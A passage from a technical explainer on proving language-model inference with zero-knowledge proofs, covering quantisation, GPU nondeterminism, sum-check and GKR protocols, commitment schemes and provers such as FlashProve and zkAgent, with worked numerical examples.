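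| table with 65,536 entries (Wang) | 1 lookup | 0.026% on average for GELU, 0.003% for the inverse square root |

In Bionetta, using groups of 8 bits reduces the number of constraints for a layer with 100 ReLUs from 25,500 to about 3,700. Counts for different systems are not directly comparable, because lookup time also depends on table size.

Wang found that tables with 65,536 entries (2¹⁶, or 16-bit tables) had no measurable effect on the perplexity of several language models with up to 1.1 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. When Yoon and colleagues used 16-bit tables for all the non-linear functions in nine models, GPT-2 was almost unaffected, but perplexity rose sharply in some larger models, by a factor of 32 in Qwen2.5-14B and more than 1,000 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It also tripled in a Llama model with 1.1 billion parameters, the same size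 as one of Wang's. The two studies may have chosen different input ranges for their tables.

Yoon and colleagues traced most of the damage to the inverse square root in RMSNorm. At one point in Qwen2.5-7B, the table had to cover inputs from 0 to about 65,461, so neighbouring entries were almost 1 apart. Two-thirds of the inputs were small enough to round to zero, so the network normalised its values incorrectly. With a 24-bit table, whose entries were 0.004 apart, perplexity returned almost exactly to its original level.

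Using 24-bit tables everywhere would slow proving unnecessarily, because each one has nearly 17 million entries. In GPT-2, enlarging the tables for GELU and the softmax exponential from 16 to 24 bits increased proving time from about 104 to 266 seconds. Reducing them to 8 bits ruined the model's predictions and barely shortened proving time, because the tables were no longer the slowest part. The best compromise was to enlarge only the RMSNorm tables.

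The same study found that weights tolerate coarse quantisation better than activations, the intermediate values that depend on the input. Perplexity rose by at most about 20% with 8-bit weights, but more than tenfold in most models with 8-bit activations. Those models needed at least 12 or 14 bits for their activations. In the GPT-2 models, going from 8 to 16 bits made little difference to proving time, because the number of operations stayed the same. Lower precision may therefore not speed up proving, even though it saves memory and computing time in ordinary use.

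The provider usually has to choose the scales before seeing the input, because calculating them for each input would require more constraints. It runs the model on sample texts, records the largest activations, and sets the scales to fit them. If a later input produces activations too large for these scales, the system has to cut them off at the largest value the scales allow.

### Floating-point results on a GPU

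Some systems avoid quantisation by proving the floating-point computation itself. But each addition then requires constraints for aligning the numbers, rounding the result and adjusting its exponent. Yoon and colleagues estimated that proving the main matrix multiplications in one of Qwen2.5-14B's 48 blocks would take 34 hours for a single input token, compared with 95 seconds using integers. Most providers that offer proofs will therefore prove an integer model, even if they serve customers with a floating-point one.

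The two models can disagree. An applicant with an income of $26,000 and debts of $22,000 has the input (2.6, 2.2), which the original example network approves with a score of 0.2. At scale 4, the input becomes (10, 9), the pre-activations are 11 and 7, and the score is 11 − 7 − 4 = 0, so the applicant is refused. An honest lender who approved this applicant could not prove its decision. At scale 16, the score would be 0.25 and the decisions would match, but no fixed scale prevents every disagreement close to the boundary.

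A floating-point model can give different outputs for the same input. Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of an addition can depend on the order of the terms. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0078 after rounding. Starting with 1 instead gives a total of 1, because 1 + 0.0016 rounds back to 1, and so does 1 + 0.0027.

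A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts, adds up the parts at the same time and then combines the results. The order of the additions depends on which version of the program, or kernel, the software selects. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that this choice varies with the type of GPU and the dimensions of the data. The circuits that multiply matrices also round intermediate results differently from one generation of GPU to the next.

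Even on the same machine, a customer's result can depend on how busy the service is. Providers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes with demand. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how this alters the order of addition, and how the resulting small differences accumulate from layer to layer until the model outputs a different word.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect by running models on two types of GPU, with two or four GPUs and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most likely next token, so there was no deliberate randomness. In BF16, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics competition still had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by up to 9,000 tokens. The model often had two almost equally likely candidates for the next token. In one case, "have" led "know" by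 46.65% to 46.64% in one run but trailed it in another, and the answers diverged from there. With 32-bit numbers, most of the variation disappeared.

An auditor who has the weights might try to verify an answer by running the model again. If the results differ slightly, the cause could be a different batch size or a dishonest provider. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the auditor can usually tell which. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between GPUs were the same. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The only unpredictable results came from a few kernels that added partial sums in whatever order the sums finished. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that exactly reproduced the results of several types of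 Nvidia GPU, so an auditor may not need the same hardware.

Integer sums do not have this problem, because they are exact in any order as long as they stay within range. A provider can therefore give customers the integer model's answers, so that the proof covers the answers they receive. Otherwise, the proof shows what the integer model would have answered, which is only indirect evidence about the answer the customer received.

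Some systems instead tolerate some rounding error. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* limits the total error and accepts values within that limit. The limit has to be tight because a dishonest prover can exploit any error it allows. When two tokens' scores are as close as those of "have" and "know", even a tiny error can change which one the model picks.

A provider that serves one model and proves another should also show how closely the two models agree. Similar perplexity is not enough, because perplexity is an average over many predictions. Yoon and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of the original and quantised versions of five models. With 16-bit weights and activations and the larger RMSNorm tables, the probabilities stayed close to the originals. With 12 bits, they were further off in all five models, even though some still had acceptable perplexity.

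## Proving the arithmetic with few checks

Once a neural network is written as exact equations between integers, a verifier with all the values could check each equation, but this would take at least as long as running the network and would reveal the weights. Proof systems avoid both problems by reducing the whole computation to a few equations checked at random points. If any step of the computation is wrong, these checks almost certainly fail.

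### Freivalds' check

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The first layer of the example network multiplies the input by the matrix

W = [[2, −1], [1, 1]]

before adding the biases. Each inner pair of brackets is a row, so the input (3, 2) gives 2·3 − 2 = 4 and 3 + 2 = 5, or (4, 5). The lender can process two applicants together by writing their inputs side by side as columns. For (3, 2) and (2, 1), the input matrix is B = [[3, 2], [2, 1]] and the product is D = [[4, 3], [5, 3]].

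In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such a product. The verifier picks a random vector v and tests whether W·(B·v) = D·v. With v = (2, 7), B·v is (20, 11) and both sides are (29, 31). If the prover had written 6 instead of 5 in D, the right-hand side would be (29, 33) and the test would fail.

The check only multiplies matrices by vectors. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for computing the product in the usual way. If the entries of v are chosen uniformly at random from a finite field F with |F| elements, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/|F|. This is because, for any choice of the other entries in v, at most one value of the entry that multiplies a wrong number lets the error go undetected.

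If a recent proof claimed by OpenAI is correct, checking a product of large matrices will always take fewer operations than recomputing it. Maier (2026) explains the claimed result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Under that result, even the best possible method for multiplying n × n matrices needs about n^(9/4) operations, while Freivalds' check needs about 3n².

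However, the verifier needs all three matrices for this check. In a network with many layers, the prover would have to send every layer's results along with the weights.

### Multilinear extensions

The verifier can check a matrix without seeing it by asking for the value of a related polynomial at a random point. This polynomial has many variables, each with degree 1, which is more convenient here than the one-variable, high-degree polynomials in the earlier section on commitments.

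Take the pair (4, 5), and number its entries 0 and 1. The polynomial 4(1 − X) + 5X = 4 + X equals 4 at X = 0 and 5 at X = 1, and it also has values everywhere else, such as 14 at X = 10. For the matrix W, one variable Y selects the row and another variable X selects the column:

W̃(Y, X) = 2(1 − Y)(1 − X) − (1 − Y)X + Y(1 − X) + YX = 2 − Y − 3X + 3XY

This is the multilinear extension of W, the only polynomial that has degree at most 1 in each variable and matches the matrix when the variables are 0 or 1. The tilde marks an extension. A table with 2ᵏ entries needs k variables, so 24 variables are enough for almost 17 million weights.

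Changing one entry of a table changes its extension almost everywhere. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree d agree at a random point with probability at most d/|F|. For example, the extensions of (4, 5) and (4, 6) are 4 + X and 4 + 2X, which agree only at X = 0.

### The sum-check protocol

An entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms. The sum-check protocol lets a verifier check such a sum by evaluating the formula for its terms at a single random point. Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, sets it out for a polynomial g in n variables. The prover wants to show that the values of g add up to H when each variable takes the values 0 and 1:

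1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X₁), which should be the sum of g over all variables except the first. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H.
2. The verifier picks a random number r₁, called a challenge, and fixes the first variable at r₁. The remaining sum should now be g₁(r₁).
3. The prover sends g₂(X₂), the sum over all variables from the third on. The verifier checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = g₁(r₁) and picks a challenge r₂ for the second variable.
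4. After n rounds every variable has a fixed value, and the verifier checks that gₙ(rₙ) = g(r₁, …, rₙ).

Suppose the prover claims that the four entries of W add up to 3. Summing W̃ over the two columns gives g₁(Y) = 1 + Y, and g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. If the first challenge is 10, the prover has to justify g₁(10) = 11. It sends g₂(X) = −8 + 27X, and g₂(0) + g₂(1) = −8 + 19 = 11. If the second challenge is 5, then g₂(5) = 127, which is 30 modulo 97. The verifier accepts because W̃(10, 5) is also 30.

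A prover who starts with a false total cannot send the true g₁, because its values at 0 and 1 would not add up to that total. It has to send a different polynomial. If both have degree at most d, they agree at no more than d points, so the prover almost certainly has a false value to defend in the next round too. Each round gives the prover a chance of at most d/|F| to escape, so its overall chance is at most

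n·d/|F|.

For n = 24 and d = 2, the bound is 48/|F|. It is about 2⁻²⁴⁸ in a 254-bit field, but about 2⁻²⁵, or one in 45 million, in a 31-bit field. Systems that use 31-bit numbers therefore usually draw their challenges from an extension field, whose elements consist of several such numbers. With four numbers per element, the bound falls to about 2⁻¹¹⁸.

The verifier's work grows with n, not with the 2ⁿ terms of the sum. The honest prover processes all the terms in the first round, but their number halves in each later round, so in total it processes about twice as many terms as the original sum has.

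### Thaler's protocol for matrix multiplication

Sum-check can replace Freivalds' check because the extension of a matrix product is itself a sum. If D = A·B, then for any r₁ and r₂

D̃(r₁, r₂) = Σₖ Ã(r₁, k)·B̃(k, r₂),

where k runs over the columns of A. Each of r₁, r₂ and k stands for a list of variables if the matrices are large.

For the first layer of the example network, the prover claims that W·(3, 2) = (4, 5), with all arithmetic modulo 97. The protocol has these steps:

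1. The verifier picks r = 10 and evaluates the extension of (4, 5), which gives 4 + 10 = 14.
2. The prover has to show that 14 is the sum of W̃(10, X)·x̃(X) over X = 0 and X = 1. Here W̃(10, X) = −8 + 27X, and x̃(X) = 3 − X is the extension of the input.
3. The prover multiplies these and sends g(X) = −24 + 89X − 27X². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −24 + 38 = 14.
4. The verifier picks the challenge 5 and computes g(5) = −254, which is 37 modulo 97.
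5. The verifier compares this with W̃(10, 5)·x̃(5) = 30·(−2) = −60, which is also 37.

A prover who claims (4, 6) has to defend 24 instead of 14, because 4 + 2·10 = 24. The true g now fails the check in step 3, so the prover needs another quadratic. A false quadratic passes the challenge with probability at most 2/97. One of the best choices is −14 + 78X − 26X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 24. It agrees with g only at 1 and 10. At 5 it gives 17 instead of 37, so the verifier rejects the claim.

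Thaler's prover can compute the product of two n × n matrices by any method, and then needs only about n² more operations to produce the proof. In Thaler's tests with 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, a simple program took 18 seconds to multiply them as ordinary integers and 74 seconds in a finite field. Producing the proof took another 0.13 seconds, and the verifier took 2.9 seconds.

### From layer to layer with GKR

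Thaler's protocol leaves the verifier with a claim about the inputs to a multiplication, which may be the results of an earlier layer. The GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, applies another sum-check to that claim and repeats this layer by layer from the output back to the input. The verifier never needs the full results of the layers in between.

In the example network, the lender claims that s = 1. Since s = h₁ − h₂ − 1, the difference h₁ − h₂ should be 2. This is a sum of two products, in which the output weights (1, −1) multiply the hidden values (4, 2). The extensions of these two pairs are 1 − 2X and 4 − 2X, so the prover sends

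g(X) = (1 − 2X)(4 − 2X) = 4 − 10X + 4X²,

and g(0) + g(1) = 4 − 2 = 2. If the challenge is 10, the verifier computes g(10) = 304. It obtains the extension of the output weights at 10, which is −19, from the prover's commitment. The prover supplies −16 as the extension of the hidden values, and the verifier checks that −19·(−16) = 304.

The prover must now justify the −16. Both pre-activations are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. In general, the proof needs an extra step here, using the hints or lookups described earlier. The biases in the first layer are 0 and −3, and their extension at 10 is −30. Before the biases are added, the extension should therefore be −16 + 30 = 14. The prover justified this value in the previous example, so the same steps complete the proof. This time, the verifier has not seen (4, 5) or (4, 2).

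GKR works for any computation that consists of layers of additions and multiplications. If V(b) and V(c) are values in one layer, the value U(a) in the next layer satisfies

Ũ(a) = Σ [add(a, b, c)·(Ṽ(b) + Ṽ(c)) + mult(a, b, c)·Ṽ(b)·Ṽ(c)],

where the sum runs over all pairs b, c. The function add is 1 if the computation obtains a by adding b and c, and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication. The formula uses the multilinear extensions of both functions.

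A sum-check on this formula ends with claims about Ṽ at two random points. If each claim led to two more, the number of claims would double with every layer. To prevent this, the prover sends a polynomial that gives the values of Ṽ along the line through both points, and the verifier picks a random point on the line. The next sum-check then only needs to check the value of Ṽ at that point.

The messages grow with the number of layers and only logarithmically with the number of operations. In a straightforward implementation, the prover's work could grow with the cube of the number of operations. For computations with a regular structure, Thaler reduced the work to be proportional to the number of operations, and the resulting prover took less than ten times as long as simply doing the calculation.

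In a later survey, *Sum-check Is All You Need* (2025), Thaler divides a prover's work into committing to data and proving that the committed data are valid. He argues that the fastest systems use sum-check to reduce both. In GKR, for instance, the prover can often commit to the weights and inputs without committing to every intermediate result. It must still commit to the hints for ReLU and other non-linear functions.

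### Opening a commitment at the final point

At the end of the example, the verifier needs x̃(5) and W̃(10, 5). It can compute x̃(5) itself because the input is public. For W̃(10, 5), the prover opens its commitment to the weights, meaning it supplies the value 30 and proves that the committed polynomial equals 30 at (10, 5).

In KZG, such a proof is a commitment to a quotient. With several variables, there is one quotient for each:

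W̃(Y, X) − 127 = (Y − 10)(3X − 1) + (X − 5)·27

127 equals 30 modulo 97. The prover sends commitments to 3X − 1 and 27, and the verifier uses pairings to check the equation at the secret point from the setup. A matrix with 17 million weights would need 24 quotients.

Other schemes need neither pairings nor a secret point. In *KZG vs IPA vs FRI*, Campagnaro, Callegari and colleagues explain two of the most widely used, which both repeatedly fold the data in half.

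An inner product argument (IPA) starts from a list of points on an elliptic curve. The prover multiplies each point by one coefficient of its polynomial and adds up the results to get the commitment. The polynomial's value at a number x is also a sum of products, each a coefficient times a power of x. To prove that value, the prover splits the list of coefficients and the list of powers in half and commits to the cross terms between the halves. The verifier sends a random number, which both parties use to merge the halves. After about log₂ d rounds, where d is the number of coefficients, only single numbers remain to check.

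FRI uses only hash functions. The prover computes the values of its polynomial at many more points than the degree requires and commits to them with a Merkle tree. It then separates the even and odd powers. The polynomial used earlier for the output weights, f(X) = X² − 3X + 1, has the even part X² + 1 and the odd part −3X. The prover writes Y for X², multiplies the odd part's coefficient, −3, by a random number from the verifier, and adds the product to Y + 1. If the random number is 2, the result is Y + 1 + 2·(−3) = Y − 5, which has half the degree of f. A second fold with the random number 7 gives the constant −5 + 7 = 2.

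The verifier checks a few random positions in each fold. For instance, f(3) = 1 and f(−3) = 19, so the even part is (1 + 19)/2 = 10 and the odd part, divided by X, is (1 − 19)/6 = −3. The next polynomial should equal 10 + 2·(−3) = 4 at Y = 9, and it does, since 9 − 5 = 4. If the committed values are far from those of any polynomial of the right degree, at least one check will almost certainly fail. To prove that f(5) = 11, the prover applies FRI to the same quotient as in KZG, (f(X) − 11)/(X − 5).

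### Lookup arguments

Range checks and non-linear functions rely on the prover's values appearing in a table. LogUp, a common lookup argument, turns this condition into a sum of fractions. If the prover looks up the values a₁, a₂, … in a table with entries t₁, t₂, …, then

Σᵢ 1/(X − aᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ),

where mⱼ is the number of times the prover looked up tⱼ.

Suppose a range check uses a table of the numbers from 0 to 7, and the prover looks up 4, 2 and 4. Both sides then equal 1/(X − 2) + 2/(X − 4). If the prover also looked up 9, the left side would contain 1/(X − 9), and no choice of counts could produce this term on the right.

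The prover commits to the values and counts, and the verifier picks a random X. Since division is awkward in a proof, the prover supplies each fraction as a hint, and the proof checks it by multiplication. Two sum-checks then add up the two sides. If the table contains pairs, as for ReLU, the verifier first uses another random number, γ, to merge each pair into a single number. For example, (8, 8) becomes 8 + 8γ.

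The field must be large for this test to be reliable, because multiplying out the fractions gives a polynomial whose degree can approach the number of lookups and table entries combined. With a million lookups in a table of 65,536 entries, a false value could pass with a probability of about 1 in 1,900 if X came from a 31-bit field. The number of lookups must also be smaller than the prime p. Modulo 97, a prover could look up the forbidden value 9 exactly 97 times, and the fractions would add up to zero.

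### Masking for zero knowledge

The messages in a plain sum-check can reveal the model's weights. In the first-layer example, the verifier knows that x̃(X) = 3 − X, so it can divide g(X) by 3 − X to get W̃(10, X) = −8 + 27X. At X = 0, this gives −9·w₁₁ + 10·w₂₁ = −8, where w₁₁ and w₂₁ are the two weights in the first column. If the verifier knows all weights are whole numbers between −4 and 4, the only solution is w₁₁ = 2 and w₂₁ = 1. The same calculation at X = 1 reveals the other two weights.

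The prover can prevent this by adding a random polynomial to its messages. Before the sum-check starts, it commits to a random quadratic, say p(X) = 20 + 33X + 50X², and announces that p(0) + p(1) = 26 modulo 97. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 3, and they run the protocol on g + 3p. The total should be 14 + 3·26 = 92. The prover sends 36 + 91X + 26X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 92 modulo 97. The verifier can't separate g from p. The prover can't use p to hide a false total, because it chose p before it knew the multiplier.

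The final opening also reveals some information about the weights, since 30 is a combination of all four. One remedy is to add c·X(1 − X) to W̃, where c is a random number. This term is zero at X = 0 and X = 1, so the weights stay the same. At X = 5 it adds −20c, so the opened value is equally likely to be any number modulo 97. The commitment must also be hiding.

*Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) measures how well such masking works in a system based on FRI. A program given only the public input can produce challenges and opened values whose distribution differs from the real one by at most 2⁻¹²². This result does not cover the commitments.

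### Removing the interaction

A provider with millions of customers cannot easily exchange messages with each one, and a regulator may want to check a proof years later. In the protocols described so far, the verifier sends only random numbers, so the Fiat–Shamir transform can remove the interaction by replacing those numbers with the output of a hash function.

In the first-layer example, the prover hashes the commitment to the weights, the input and the claimed result, and uses the hash as the first challenge. It then computes g(X) and hashes everything so far, including g, to get the second challenge. The proof consists of the prover's messages and openings. The verifier recomputes the hashes and runs the same checks as before.

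*Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) stresses that the prover must fix each commitment before the hash determines its challenge. If the prover knew in advance that the second challenge would be 5, it could support the false result (4, 6) with −14 + 77X − 25X². This quadratic's values at 0 and 1 sum to 24, as required, and its value at 5 is 37 modulo 97, the same as the true g's. Including g in the hash prevents this, because any change to g also changes the challenge.

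Without a live verifier, however, the prover can retry in private, for example by changing a random number in its commitment until it gets a favourable challenge. A chance of one in 45 million is therefore too high, because a computer can make that many attempts. Security proofs for the transform also usually treat the hash function as a perfectly random function, or random oracle, which real hash functions only approximate.

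A short proof of this kind is called a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge), or a zkSNARK if it is also zero-knowledge. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents an example called FlashProve.

### Recursion and folding

Some computations, such as a long training run, are too large to prove in one piece. The prover can split them into steps, but if each step had a separate proof, the verifier would have to check thousands of proofs. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so with recursion, each proof also shows that the previous one is valid. The verifier then has to check only the last proof.

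Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, combine GKR-style proofs with recursion to prove that successive training steps were carried out correctly. The size of the final proof and the time to check it do not depend on the number of steps. The prover runs 43 times faster than it would with general-purpose recursion.

Recursion helps only if checking a proof is simpler than the step it covers. Alpen Labs' *current state of snarks* notes that in Bulletproofs, a system based on inner product arguments, the equations for checking a proof could outnumber those in the original computation. The later system Halo avoided this by postponing the computationally heavy part of each check and combining the postponed parts. This idea led to folding schemes such as Nova and HyperNova.

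Folding merges two claims into one before the prover has proved either. Suppose the prover correctly claims that W·(3, 2) = (4, 5) and W·(2, 1) = (3, 3). The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and both parties add ten times the second claim to the first. This gives W·(23, 12) = (34, 35), which is also true. If the prover had instead claimed (4, 6) for the first result, the merged claim would have been W·(23, 12) = (34, 36), which is false. When at least one of the original claims is false, at most one choice of random number makes the merged claim true.

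Multiplying two private values complicates this. If a₁·b₁ = c₁ and a₂·b₂ = c₂, then (a₁ + 10a₂)(b₁ + 10b₂) also contains the cross terms 10(a₁b₂ + a₂b₁). Nova adds an error term to the equation to account for these, and the prover commits to the cross terms before it learns the random number. After folding all the steps, the prover needs a full proof only for the final merged claim.

### Elliptic-curve and hash-based commitments

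The choice of commitment scheme is largely independent of the rest of the proof system. KZG and IPA use elliptic curves, while FRI uses hash functions. The sizes in this table, from Campagnaro and colleagues, are for one opening of a polynomial with d coefficients.

| | KZG | IPA | FRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof size | about 48 bytes | 1.5–3 KB | 40–200 KB |
| Prover's work | proportional to d, mostly curve arithmetic | proportional to d, mostly curve arithmetic | proportional to d·log d, mostly hashing and field arithmetic |
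| Verifier's work | two pairings | up to proportional to d | proportional to (log d)² |
| Setup | requires destroying a secret number | no secret | no secret |
| Resists quantum computers | no | no | probably |

Hash-based schemes avoid the slow arithmetic on 256-bit numbers that elliptic curves require. In a benchmark that Campagnaro and colleagues discuss, the fastest FRI software committed to data about ten times as fast as the best KZG software on a laptop. On a server with 96 processor cores, the advantage shrank to a factor of two or three, because curve arithmetic is easy to divide among many cores.

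The differences between commitment schemes are smaller in a complete proof. Xia and colleagues proved the computation of one transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, using the same GKR software with different commitment schemes. With elliptic curves, the proof was 0.90 to 0.96 MB and took about 14 seconds to generate and about 6 to verify. With a hash-based scheme called Orion, the proof was 6.56 MB but took only 9.3 seconds to generate and 2.4 to verify. The hash-based version also used a smaller field, which may explain part of the speedup. Sum-checks took more than 80% of the proving time in every version, so the commitment scheme had limited effect on it.

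A provider can combine the two kinds of scheme by producing a hash-based proof quickly and then using KZG to prove that the first proof is valid. The customer receives a small proof, but its security again depends on elliptic curves and the setup.

The security of hash-based schemes depends on how many positions the verifier checks. Designers of many systems chose this number based on unproved conjectures about how reliably each check detects false data. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved the most optimistic of these. *SoK* (Skatharoudis, 2026), a review of hash-based commitments, notes that a weaker guarantee, the Johnson bound, still holds, and considers the practical effect modest. For example, if the prover commits to four times as many values as the degree requires, each check reduces a cheating prover's chances by a factor of about two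 under the Johnson bound, compared with about four under the conjecture. Relying only on the proven bound can therefore double the number of checks, which makes the proof larger.

A powerful enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problem behind elliptic-curve schemes, which would let a prover open a KZG or IPA commitment to a false value. This would not affect proofs already checked, but a commitment published today would no longer bind a provider to its model. Baird (2026), in *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps*, reports that blockchain developers are already planning to move to quantum-resistant cryptography.

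Some schemes may fail sooner. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers can attack a cryptographic system behind privacy applications such as Tornado Cash. The warning does not apply to all elliptic-curve cryptography, since the foundation considers ordinary Ethereum wallets safe and their signatures also depend on an elliptic curve. Anyone choosing a commitment scheme should still check whether the warning covers the curve they plan to use.

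## Proving which model gave an answer

A proof of inference for a language model combines the commitments, exact arithmetic, sum-checks and lookup arguments described so far. By November 2026, a single graphics processor could produce such a proof for a model with 400 billion parameters, but proving an answer still took at least 70 times as much computing as generating it.

### From commitment to verification

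To choose the next token (a word or part of a word), a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the token with the highest logit. The program adds this token to the text and runs the model again.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives detailed figures for FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The test used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and one Nvidia H100 processor. The steps are much the same in other systems:

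1. Commitment: before serving anyone, the provider commits to the weights and publishes the commitment. This takes FlashProve about 39 minutes and is enough for roughly 16 million requests. Each user downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once.
2. Generation: the user sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model and returns the answer.
3. Witness: the provider repeats the calculation in exact arithmetic and records the intermediate values, including activations, remainders from rescaling and table lookups.
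4. Proof: the provider commits to the parts of the witness that the proof needs, runs the sum-checks and opens the weight commitment at the resulting random points. For a request of 1,024 tokens, this takes FlashProve about nine seconds and gives a proof of almost 19 MB.
5. Verification: the user checks the proof against the prompt, the answer and the published commitment. This takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and requires neither the weights nor a GPU.

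Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. FlashProve also loads the weights one layer at a time. It therefore needs only one GPU with 80 GB of memory, plus about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, or 94 times under the heaviest load in the test. A provider that proved every answer would need at least 70 extra GPUs for each one that serves customers. This is still a large improvement over the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, possibly on different hardware, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

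### Proving a whole answer at once

The obvious way to prove a long answer is to prove each run of the model separately. But each run takes in all the text so far, so the proofs would cover the same tokens again and again. For a text that grows from 1 token to 512, they would cover

1 + 2 + … + 512 = 131,328

token positions, and the provider would have to open its weight commitment 512 times. Ordinary inference avoids the repetition by keeping earlier results in memory. However, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, point out that proving the correct use of this memory is also costly.

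Once the answer is complete, the provider can prove all of it with a single run of the model, which covers each token once. Most language models use a causal mask, so the calculation at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. If the provider runs the finished text through the model, it gets the same logits at each position as it did when the text ended there. Suppose the prompt is "The sky" and the answer is "is blue". The proof shows that "is" had the highest logit after "The sky", and that "blue" had the highest logit after "The sky is". The word "blue" is already in the text when the provider calculates the logits used to choose "is", but the mask prevents it from affecting them.

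The match has to be exact, but if the provider chose its quantisation scales to fit the largest activation in the whole text, a later token could change the rounding at earlier positions. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets the scales from the weights alone.

For a 512-token text and the small language model GPT-2, zkAgent generated proofs 767 times faster than an earlier system that proves each token separately. Proving took 0.40 seconds per token, and verification time fell from 73 minutes to 0.42 seconds. A later version reduced proving time to about 0.30 seconds per token.

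The same method works for agents, which are language models that use tools such as search engines. A dishonest provider could run the right model but feed it invented search results. To rule this out, zkAgent adds a proof for each tool result that shows either that the data came from a particular website over an encrypted connection or that a particular program produced it. For one coding task, the complete proof took 100 seconds to generate and 0.28 seconds to check.

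### Systems and their speeds

zkLLM (2024) was an early proof system for models with billions of parameters. It proved one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on a 2,048-token prompt in 803 seconds. Such a run produces only one new token, and Gailly and colleagues say that zkLLM covers only certain parts of the calculation. In 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proved a run of GPT-2 about 185 times faster than ZKML, an earlier system.

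DeepProve and zkAgent then made it practical to prove whole answers from small models. DeepProve can reach 1,855 tokens per minute across several machines, about ten times its speed on one. Most of the hardware details in this table come from Xia and colleagues.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving speed | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | one A100 GPU | 803 s per run on 2,048 tokens | not given |
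| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 21.8 s per run | not given |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 174 tokens per minute | 1–3.7 s |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 86 tokens per minute | 1–3.7 s |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 0.30–0.40 s per token | 0.42 s |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | one H100 GPU | 53 tokens per second | 0.16–0.65 s |
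| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | one H100 GPU | 110 tokens per second | 17 s |

The start-up Attestable announced its prover in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reviews the announcement and compares the company's claims with the details it published. The rate of 53 tokens per second is for a single text of about 16,000 tokens, the longest the system supports, although the model itself can handle texts 16 times as long. The rate rises to 77 tokens per second with four shorter texts at once. The system converts matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers and proves the non-linear functions in floating point.

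Attestable also claims 100 bits of security and resistance to quantum computers. But noze found that the company had not named its proof system, stated its field size or published a soundness analysis, so outsiders could not check these claims. They could not repeat the speed tests either. FlashProve is easier to assess because Anthropic published its code and a specification of the protocol.

### Where the time and memory go

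Xia and colleagues timed the steps in six provers and found no single bottleneck. When they tested zkLLM on one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, opening commitments took the largest share of the time (36%) with 1,024 tokens, but building the witness took the largest share (44%) with 2,048. In DeepProve, sum-checks, lookups and rescaling together took about half the time.

Proving time increases with the length of the text because the witness grows with every token, but the weights stay the same. In proofs of fine-tuning for a model of the same size, opening the weight commitments took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048, while the time to open the commitments to intermediate values rose from 6 seconds to 55. Longer texts take less proving time per token because the fixed time is spread over more tokens. When Xia and colleagues doubled the text length in zkLLM,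 proving time rose by only 42%.

Whether a proof is possible at all often depends on how much memory is available. For Gemma 3, with just 270 million parameters, DeepProve needed 60 GB of system memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024. It failed on a GPU with 40 GB of memory but worked on one with 80 GB. Moving data between memory and processor, however, took at most 8% of proving time in the cases Xia and colleagues could measure.

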